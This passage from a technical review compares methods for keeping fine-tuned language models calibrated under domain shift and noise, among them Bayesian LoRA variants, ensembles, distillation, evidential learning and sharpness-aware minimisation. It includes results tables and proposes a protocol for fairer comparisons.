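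The trade-off between learning and forgetting can be improved, though. In the same study, LoRA with a rank of 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also improved the balance for Llama 3.1 by regularising the LoRA weights. Both studies measure forgetting by performance on earlier tasks, so they support keeping a model close to its starting point but don't show that its confidence stays calibrated.

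## Do uncertain weights, ensembles and flat minima help?

Fine-tuning with a regulariser that keeps the model close to the pretrained one still produces a single set of weights. When the training set is small, many other sets of weights would fit it about as well but give different answers on new inputs. Most of the methods in this section average the predictions of several such models. Evidential learning is meant to provide similar information about uncertainty from one model, and sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that still fit the training data well after small changes.

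The best Bayesian versions of LoRA cut ECE by more than half on data like the training set and under small shifts, but they leave a lot of calibration error under large shifts. Temperature scaling often does about as well on data like the training set and takes far less compute.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose that three fine-tuned models each give a probability that a review is positive:

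| Review | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 97% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Blender | 95% | 90% | 10% | 65% |

The models all predict the same label for the film review, so averaging leaves the confidence high. For the blender review, each model has at least 90% confidence in its own prediction, but Model 3 predicts "negative", unlike the others, so the averaged confidence is only 65%. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the models' confidences, and it is lower whenever the models predict different labels.

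Averaging also protects against large losses. If the blender review is negative, the three models' average NLL is 1.80, while their averaged prediction has an NLL of 1.05. But if all three models make the same mistake with the same confidence, averaging changes nothing. This is a risk under domain shift, because models that share their pretraining and fine-tuning data may share their errors.

### Test-time dropout and ensembles

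Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Developers normally switch it off after training. With test-time dropout, they leave it on, run the model several times on each input and average the probabilities.

A deep ensemble instead trains several models from different random starts. With LoRA, each extra model adds only its own small matrices.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared dropout and ensembles on Qwen3 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an ECE of 36.3 points on ARC-Challenge after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Ten runs with dropout lowered it only to 34.8, while an ensemble of ten lowered it to 24.5 and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 62.3%. Dropout was applied only to the LoRA matrices, at a rate of 10%, so the runs were probably too similar to give different predictions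 often.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much compute to answer a question as one model does. Distillation avoids this by training a single "student" model to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities.

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, fine-tuned two RoBERTa-base models per task, applied temperature scaling to each and averaged them to form a teacher. The student's loss was

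(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL(p*, p),

where p* is the teacher's probabilities and p the student's. This works like the anchor in EUA-Cal, with an ensemble in place of an early checkpoint. For the shifted tests, they gave each model other GLUE datasets of the same type, such as Quora questions after training on MRPC. These are averages over the tasks:

| Method | Original: ECE | Original: Brier | Shifted: ECE | Shifted: Brier |
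|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.80 | 0.122 | 19.30 | 0.290 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.39 | 0.119 | 16.35 | 0.275 |
| Ensemble of two | 6.10 | 0.118 | 16.61 | 0.276 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 4.51 | 0.116 | 15.39 | 0.267 |
| Distilled student | 4.93 | 0.121 | 15.52 | 0.272 |

The student nearly matched the ensemble under shift, but it was less than a point better than temperature scaling alone. It seems to have learned more from the teacher's temperature than from the disagreement among the teacher's members. Students kept about 41% of the improvement from ensembling and all of the improvement from temperature scaling.

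Distillation also helped a newer model, Llama 3. Xie and colleagues found that it reduced ECE from 17.2 to 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and from 6.5 to 3.8 on ARC-Easy, with no loss of accuracy.

### A probability distribution over LoRA's weights

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that the developer chooses before training. The data then make weights that fit well more probable, and the result is called the posterior. To predict, the model averages over N sets of weights θₙ drawn from the posterior:

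p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ).

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. LoRA makes approximations practical because only its small matrices need a distribution.

**Laplace-LoRA**, the method of Yang and colleagues, fits a normal distribution after training. Its centre is the fine-tuned weights, and its covariance is

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where F measures the curvature of the loss, I is the identity matrix and λ is larger for a narrower prior. For a single weight with λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5. The data say little about a weight if changing it barely affects the loss, so that weight stays uncertain. Laplace-LoRA adds nothing to the training loss and leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, so a developer can use it after any of the regularisers described so far.

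**BLoB** learns the distribution during training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, keep LoRA's matrix B as ordinary numbers but give every entry of A a mean and a standard deviation. They collect these in the matrices M and Ω. The loss is

−(average of log p(data | A, B)) + KL(q(A), P(A)),

where q is the learned distribution, P is the prior and the average is over draws of A from q. The KL term is the regulariser. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation σ, it equals, up to a constant,

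(‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²) / (2σ²) − Σ log Ωᵢⱼ.

The ‖M‖² term is weight decay on the means. Since BA is zero when A is zero, this decay pulls the model towards its pretrained weights. The logarithm grows without limit as any standard deviation approaches zero, which stops training from settling on a single set of weights. Fitting the data favours small standard deviations, because random changes to important weights make the predictions worse.

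Three later methods put the uncertainty in a smaller part of the adapter:

- **C-LoRA**, from Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, changes the update from BA to BEA, where E is a small square matrix. A small network computes a separate distribution for E from each input, so the loss has one KL term per training example.
- **Bayesian-LoRA**, from Lin and colleagues, generates both A and B from small random matrices. Its loss has one KL term for these matrices and another for the noise added when they are expanded into A and B.
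- **DALorRA**, from Zhang and colleagues, splits the update into its r components and gives each an on-off switch with a learned probability πⱼ. The KL term compares these probabilities with a prior probability π₀. If π₀ is 0.5, leaving a switch permanently on adds 0.69 to the loss, so the component has to improve the fit by at least that much.

### Results under small and large shifts

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in the OpenBookQA shift tests described earlier, with Llama 3.1. Each cell gives accuracy (%) / ECE (points) / NLL:

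| Method | OpenBookQA (original) | ARC-Challenge (small shift) | College chemistry (large shift) | College physics (large shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 87.9 / 9.8 / 0.61 | 81.5 / 14.5 / 1.07 | 45.8 / 32.5 / 1.91 | 42.4 / 38.4 / 2.25 |
| Ensemble | 87.4 / 8.2 / 0.45 | 79.6 / 11.4 / 0.72 | 49.7 / 18.9 / 1.40 | 44.4 / 26.8 / 1.50 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9 / 8.9 / 0.94 | 81.1 / 7.8 / 1.17 | 48.3 / 14.5 / 1.27 | 46.2 / 13.2 / 1.28 |
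| BLoB | 87.7 / 3.4 / 0.38 | 78.7 / 7.0 / 0.61 | 43.8 / 14.8 / 1.23 | 47.0 / 12.3 / 1.28 |
| C-LoRA | 86.9 / 6.5 / 0.40 | 81.6 / 7.1 / 0.55 | 45.6 / 26.5 / 1.66 | 40.4 / 30.3 / 1.88 |
| DALorRA | 88.2 / 3.1 / 0.36 | 81.6 / 6.2 / 0.54 | 50.0 / 14.6 / 1.25 | 47.2 / 15.5 / 1.25 |

On ARC-Easy, the other small shift, DALorRA lowered ECE from 10.8 to 3.8 points. Test-time dropout again had little effect, with an ECE of 13.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 33.1 on physics.

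The best methods more than halved ECE on the college subjects, but it stayed at 12 points or more. The NLL of these methods, about 1.25, was only slightly better than the 1.39 of uniform guessing. C-LoRA helped on ARC but much less on the college subjects, possibly because the network that sets its uncertainty was trained only on OpenBookQA questions, and nothing in training makes it raise that uncertainty for unfamiliar ones.

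With only about 100 questions per college subject, sampling noise alone could produce an ECE of roughly 10 points. The law and health questions in MMLU number over a thousand each, so they give a more reliable picture. Lin and colleagues used them to test Llama 2 after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 67.9 / 22.2 / 1.30 | 37.4 / 35.2 / 2.12 | 48.3 / 34.2 / 2.09 |
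| Temperature scaling | 68.0 / 9.4 / 0.90 | 37.4 / 22.7 / 1.65 | 47.7 / 17.4 / 1.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2 / 5.5 / 0.85 | 37.3 / 23.9 / 1.68 | 49.1 / 17.6 / 1.35 |
| BLoB | 67.7 / 9.6 / 0.83 | 37.4 / 25.3 / 2.01 | 47.3 / 16.4 / 1.94 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 69.5 / 8.1 / 0.82 | 37.9 / 16.5 / 1.42 | 50.6 / 12.9 / 1.20 |

Here the remaining miscalibration is too large to be noise. On the law questions, every method had a worse NLL than uniform guessing.

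Bayesian-LoRA's lead is less certain. Its BLoB figures for ARC match those Wang and colleagues published in 2024, and its reported accuracy differs with temperature scaling, which can't change accuracy. The results therefore seem to come from different runs. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which could explain part of the improvement if the other methods didn't use it.

### Is temperature scaling enough?

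Samplawski and colleagues doubt that these question sets are a good test of Bayesian fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 already answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards, so the results mostly reflect what it knew from pretraining. They also used Winogrande, where the model had more to learn, with training sets of several sizes. The table gives ECE for this model on test data from the same source as the training data:

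| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, 640 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.6 | 7.9 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.7 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 | 42.9 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 3.5 |

Temperature scaling and BLoB were almost equal on both sets of science questions. BLoB was slightly ahead on Winogrande, even though Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on about 30,000 held-out examples. A developer with only 640 labelled examples would have to set some of them aside to fit the temperature. With the large training set, there was much less overconfidence for any method to remove.

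Laplace-LoRA was unreliable. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 88%, so an ECE of 42.9 points must come mostly from underconfidence.

In the same study, Samplawski and colleagues also tested input noise, though in images. They fine-tuned an image-reading version of Qwen3 to answer questions about medical scans, then added random noise to the scans. Accuracy fell sharply with every method. On the questions they got wrong, the Bayesian models spread their probability more widely than the ordinary model did, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

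### Evidential learning

Evidential learning produces a distribution over the label probabilities in a single run. For each label k, the model outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1. The predicted probability of label k is

pₖ = αₖ / (α₁ + … + α_K).

With four options and no evidence, every α is 1 and every option gets 25%. Parameters of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give the first option 70%, and so do 70, 10, 10 and 10, but the larger parameters indicate less uncertainty about that probability. An ordinary softmax can't represent this difference.

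The model can still become overconfident by predicting too much evidence. To reduce this, IB-EDL adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information from the input can reach the output. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, plain evidential learning lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge from 17.2 to 11.3 points, and IB-EDL lowered it to 4.0, with accuracy within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. On ARC-Easy the two were almost equal, at 2.6 and 2.5 points. Both methods improved adaptive ECE much less, as discussed for IB-EDL in the section on measurement.

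### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Two sets of weights can have the same training loss but differ in how quickly the loss rises around them. Suppose that both have a loss of 0.10. If moving the weights a short distance raises the loss to 0.60 in one case and 0.12 in the other, the second set lies in a flat minimum. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flat minima by training on the worst loss nearby:

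minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original weights. FreeLB has a similar objective but perturbs the input embeddings instead of the weights.

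Flatness might improve calibration because inflated logits make the loss on misclassified examples more sensitive to small changes in the weights. There is little evidence for this in language models. Xie and colleagues tested CSAM, a variant designed for calibration, on Llama 3. ECE fell from 17.2 to 13.2 points on ARC-Challenge and by a little over 1 point on ARC-Easy and SciQ. Accuracy rose by less than a point on all three. CSAM is therefore safe for accuracy, but it reduces overconfidence less than BLoB or temperature scaling does.

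### Training and inference costs

Most of these methods add little to training time but a lot to the time needed for each answer. The table gives both as multiples of ordinary LoRA:

| Method | Training time | Inference time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | Lin and colleagues |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.1 | 4.4 | Lin and colleagues |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.2 | 2.8 | Lin and colleagues |
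| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.1 | 6.3 | Lin and colleagues |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 1.1 | 10.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| C-LoRA, 10 samples | 2.7–3.8 | 5.5–6.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DALorRA, 10 samples | 0.6–0.7 | 6.2–7.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

These times are for equal numbers of training steps. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most tasks and the other methods for 5,000, so its total training time would be roughly the same as theirs despite its slower steps. Laplace-LoRA also needs far more memory than the others when it makes predictions, and Samplawski and colleagues found that this gets worse as models grow.

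Test-time dropout needs one run of the model for each dropout sample. Distilling an ensemble of N models takes about N + 1 times the ordinary training, but the student model then runs at normal speed. Sharpness-aware minimisation roughly doubles training time and adds no time at inference. Evidential learning and temperature scaling each need only one run per answer.

A developer can also skip the sampling and use the average weights, which makes inference about as fast as with ordinary LoRA. When Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 29.0 points with ordinary LoRA to 20.6 with BLoB's average weights and 9.6 with ten samples, so more than half of the improvement came from averaging predictions across the samples.

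## How do the regularisers compare when tested together?

Most papers compare a new regulariser with a few others, on models and data the researchers chose themselves. Comparisons of many methods on the same model are more informative. In the most recent one under domain shift, published by Xie and colleagues in October 2026, several methods reduced overconfidence, but some increased it and none clearly raised accuracy. There is almost no evidence about calibration on noisy or adversarial text, so it is still unclear which regulariser works best there.

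### Twelve methods on one Llama model

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC-Easy, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. The table gives ECE averaged over three runs, with accuracy in brackets:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.25 (79.8) | 6.72 (92.4) | 25.42 (72.1) |
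| Label smoothing | 18.69 (76.2) | 4.98 (90.9) | 21.82 (72.2) |
| Focal loss | 16.26 (77.0) | 5.47 (91.0) | 19.49 (72.9) |
| CRL | 21.47 (75.8) | 8.07 (91.2) | 25.01 (72.5) |
| Distillation | 16.55 (77.9) | 5.17 (92.0) | 21.84 (72.7) |
| MbLS | 23.50 (75.7) | 8.32 (91.4) | 27.86 (71.0) |
| CSAM | 20.80 (77.9) | 7.21 (92.4) | 25.33 (73.5) |
| Mixup | 17.85 (78.5) | 6.14 (91.9) | 23.78 (71.1) |
| MIT-A | 16.81 (79.7) | 6.64 (91.6) | 21.83 (73.4) |
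| Evidential learning | 13.27 (79.7) | 2.32 (92.7) | 18.40 (72.5) |
| IB-EDL | 11.14 (79.8) | 3.17 (92.4) | 16.05 (72.2) |
| EUA-Cal | 9.25 (77.6) | 2.50 (92.2) | 12.48 (73.1) |

CRL trains a model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. MbLS penalises differences between logits only when they exceed a set margin.

EUA-Cal, Xie and colleagues' own method, roughly halved ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. IB-EDL came second on both and kept its accuracy, while EUA-Cal lost 2.2 points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge.

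The ordinary model's confidence hardly changed on the new questions, although its accuracy fell from 92.8% on ARC-Easy to 72.1% on CommonsenseQA. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from 99.4% to 97.5%. EUA-Cal's average confidence fell further, from at least 91.1% to at most 85.6%, but its accuracy also fell by almost 20 points.

MbLS raised ECE on all three test sets, and CRL and CSAM raised it on two. Label smoothing made no real difference on ARC-Challenge. On SciQ it lowered ECE but raised adaptive ECE from 6.64 to 7.65.

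The settings may explain some of these failures. Xie and colleagues gave MbLS a margin of 10, which lets a model put 99.99% confidence in one of four options without penalty. They also smoothed labels by only 5%, half as much as in most earlier experiments, so training still pushed the model towards about 95% confidence.

Because Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself, it is possible to keep the test set fixed and change only the training data. These are the ECE values on ARC-Challenge:

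| Method | Fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge | Fine-tuned on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24 | 18.25 |
| CSAM | 13.17 | 20.80 |
| Mixup | 10.53 | 17.85 |
| MIT-A | 6.52 | 16.81 |
| IB-EDL | 3.98 | 11.14 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.60 | 9.25 |

The ordinary model was almost equally overconfident with and without matching training data, so the shift added little to its calibration error. But the shift removed much of the regularisers' benefit. MIT-A lowered ECE by 10.7 points with matching training data and by only 1.4 without. A good result on data like the training set may therefore greatly overstate how much a regulariser will help on other data.

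### The large encoder comparison of 2022

Before decoder-only models became the usual choice, Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. It covered 120 combinations of encoder, model size, correction and loss, with six runs of each. They fine-tuned models on film reviews and tested them on restaurant reviews, and did the same from MNLI to SNLI and from SWAG to HellaSWAG.

All five kinds of encoder had higher ECE on the shifted data, and their ranking stayed much the same across tasks. The main exception was XLNet, whose ECE rose most. ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced tokens, was the best calibrated overall and also made the fewest errors. Larger versions of the encoders had lower ECE under shift but usually slightly higher ECE on the original data.

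Ensembles helped less than they had in older networks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because all the members start from the same pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes. Putting a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights raised ECE.

Results for Llama 2 also suggest that modelling uncertainty in only the last layer is not enough under shift. Lin and colleagues list results for a version of Laplace-LoRA that covers only that layer. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, this version lowered ECE from 9.8 to 5.4 points on OpenBookQA, but only from 22.2 to 21.3 on ARC-Challenge. The full version lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge to 5.5.

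Later results on data like the training set have supported Xiao and colleagues' advice to use temperature scaling. The evidence for their preferred loss, focal loss, is weaker because they compared losses only on BERT-base. Focal loss lowered Llama 3's ECE on all three of Xie and colleagues' shifted sets, but it reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.8 points.

### Which combinations have researchers tested?

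The grid compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning. A dash means none of the studies described so far measured that combination in a language model. "Pooled" means the only figure is an average over original, shifted and adversarial data.

| Method | Accuracy: shift | Accuracy: noise | Accuracy: attack | Calibration: shift | Calibration: noise | Calibration: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
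| Temperature scaling | Same | Same | Same | Mixed | Mixed | – |
| Label smoothing | Same or worse | – | – | Mixed | – | – |
| Focal loss | Mixed | – | – | Better | – | – |
| Entropy penalty | Mixed | – | – | Mixed | – | – |
| Mixup | Mixed | – | Better on HANS | Mixed | – | – |
| SMART, R3F, FreeLB | Mixed | – | Better | Pooled | – | Pooled |
| JacHess | Better | Better | – | – | – | – |
| Staying close to an earlier model | Mixed | – | – | Better | – | – |
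| Bayesian LoRA, ensembles | Mixed | – | – | Better | – | – |
| Evidential learning | Same | – | – | Better | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Mixed | – | – | Same or worse | – | – |
| Noise in the training text | Worse | Better | Better | Pooled | – | Pooled |

Temperature scaling is the only method with a result for calibration under noise, and its favourable results come from models without task fine-tuning. No method has a separate result for calibration under attack.

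The gap under attack matters because adversarial training, the usual defence, minimises the worst loss near each example but, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, does not explicitly require confidence to match accuracy there. The closest evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which measured the confidence that models state in words. ECE was high before and after the attacks, and for GPT-4 it rose in most cases. These were general-purpose models, so the results don't help a developer choose a regulariser.

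### Do robustness and calibration improve together?

Robustness and good calibration sometimes go together. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which screen text for harmful content, to give the same verdict when an input is reworded. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, although the training did not target calibration. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the encoders with lower ECE under domain shift also made fewer errors under that shift.

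Part of the link between accuracy and ECE is arithmetic. If an overconfident model keeps an average confidence of 95% while its accuracy on noisy text rises from 75% to 80%, its ECE falls from 20 to 15 points, even though its confidence scores are no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The guard models' accuracy also rose, so the same effect could explain some of their improvement in ECE.

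In other results, accuracy and calibration did not improve together. On CommonsenseQA, CSAM was the most accurate method in Xie and colleagues' comparison, but its ECE was the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. IB-EDL lowered ECE by 9 points and left accuracy unchanged.

A smoothness penalty can also improve robustness while slightly worsening calibration. Jukić and Šnajder found that Cross-Hölder regularisation raised the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT's score from 74.3 to 77.0 when 20% of the tokens were corrupted, but worsened its Brier score on clean text from 0.184 to 0.193. Testing Jukić's argument that smoothness improves calibration through robustness would require measuring both scores on the same noisy inputs.

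Research on image models shows that findings from a few similar models may not generalise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration: in a small group of related networks, average ECE was 27.2 points with standard training and 8.8 with adversarial training. In a larger and much more varied collection, adversarial training was associated with worse calibration, and the link between robustness to attacks and robustness to image corruption disappeared.

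### Can a well-calibrated model rely on shortcuts?

A shortcut that works on in-domain test data makes answers there more accurate, so high confidence in them is justified. ECE on that data therefore can't be used to tell whether a model depends on cues that will fail elsewhere.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for shortcuts in the predictions of five pretrained language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if any of the three tokens that influenced it most was also among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label. In every case, more than half the predictions met this test. They conclude that models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts.

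In some results, more frequent shortcut use went with lower expected calibration error (ECE). On CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, BERT used shortcuts in 67% of its predictions and had an ECE of 11 points, compared with 54% and 22 points for DeBERTa. But on TREC, where models classify questions by type, BERT used shortcuts most often and had by far the highest ECE.

The results call for caution for two further reasons. The count includes legitimate evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The ECE values on SST-2 are also implausible, at 44 to 47 points for models with F1 scores above 90%. Such accurate models would need confidence near 50% to have errors that large, and fine-tuned classifiers are rarely that unsure. The calculation may have measured something other than the usual ECE.

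In Delaunay's audit, the smallest model was well calibrated on ordinary sentence pairs but badly overconfident on HANS, where the shortcut fails. A model can therefore have low ECE on familiar data while relying heavily on a shortcut, although low ECE is not itself a sign of such reliance.

### How far can the comparisons be trusted?

A method's developers run most of the tests in which it wins, and they usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. Xie and colleagues chose EUA-Cal's weights from a range and picked its anchor for each model and dataset. IB-EDL and CSAM also had a range of settings, but label smoothing, focal loss and mixup had only one setting each. Jin and colleagues were fairer to the closest competitor of their method, CALM. They tuned this competitor, which also fine-tunes for calibration, about as much as CALM for each model.

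Some of the reported gains could also come from extra data. He and colleagues used shifted validation data for tuning, and the best version of JacHess used unlabelled text.

Three runs may be too few to compare the methods reliably. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge with MbLS, the average ECE was 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 10.5, so the average is a poor guide to the result of another run. EUA-Cal's 3.6-point lead over IB-EDL on CommonsenseQA is more reliable, because each method's standard deviation was about 1 point.

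Standard deviations between runs do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. CommonsenseQA has 1,221 of them, so an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The small accuracy differences in that column are therefore weak evidence that any method is better than another.

The most serious omission in Xie and colleagues' comparison is temperature scaling. They argue that corrections after training work poorly under shift, but Lin and colleagues' results show why the baseline is still necessary. The largest improvement Lin and colleagues report is an 84% reduction in Llama 2's ECE, from 30.8 to 4.9 points, on the small version of Winogrande. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 12.8, so the improvement over that baseline is 62%. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.6, half of Bayesian-LoRA's 9.2.

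### A protocol for a fairer test

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) follows several of the practices that a fair comparison needs. It fine-tuned a decision model twice with the same recipe, once with random noise in half the training items, and compared the two versions on the same test items over three runs. It chose the noise condition in advance and allowed accuracy on clean text to fall by at most 2 points.

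Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese text by 1.6 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and on noisy English text by 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5). Clean accuracy did not fall in either language. The study also found that typing noise can make a confidence threshold fitted on clean text unreliable, so it recommends calibrating on inputs with realistic noise.

A full comparison of regularisers could extend this design as follows:

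1. Choose one fine-tuning set, at least three shifted test sets with the same labels, and noisy copies of the original test set at several severities. Keep all the test data out of tuning. If a shifted domain has training data, fine-tune a reference model on it to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the questions.
2. Attack every fine-tuned model separately, with the same program and limits, and have people check that the correct labels survive. Reusing examples that fooled the ordinary model would favour its competitors.
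3. Include ordinary fine-tuning and early stopping as baselines. Test every method with and without a temperature fitted on original validation data. If a method uses extra text, give a baseline the same text.
4. Try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them by NLL on original validation data.
5. Train each method at least five times, using the same set of random starts for all of them.
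6. Report accuracy, ECE, adaptive ECE, AUROC and a proper score separately for original, shifted, noisy and adversarial data. On noisy text, also count the answers that change. In Delaunay's audit, typos lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 10 points but changed 17% of its answers.
7. Put an interval around each difference by paired resampling.
8. Compare methods at matched accuracy.

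Paired resampling draws questions from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. The researcher scores both methods on the same sample, records the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval for the difference between the methods. Each draw should also resample the training runs and keep each noisy question with its original. The main comparison should use the Brier score or NLL, because resampling inflates ECE.

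Pairing makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose two methods answer the same 1,000 questions with accuracies of 80% and 82%. If the first alone is right on 20 questions and the second alone on 40, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. Treating the two results as independent would give about 1.8 points, and the 2-point difference could easily be put down to chance.

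To compare regularisers at matched accuracy, a researcher can train models with each one at several strengths and plot ECE on the shifted data against accuracy on the original validation data. The researcher then compares the regularisers at strengths where their validation accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. A regulariser with lower ECE at the same accuracy improves calibration without reducing accuracy. If its ECE is lower only at strengths that reduce accuracy, the developer has to decide whether the better calibration is worth the lost accuracy.
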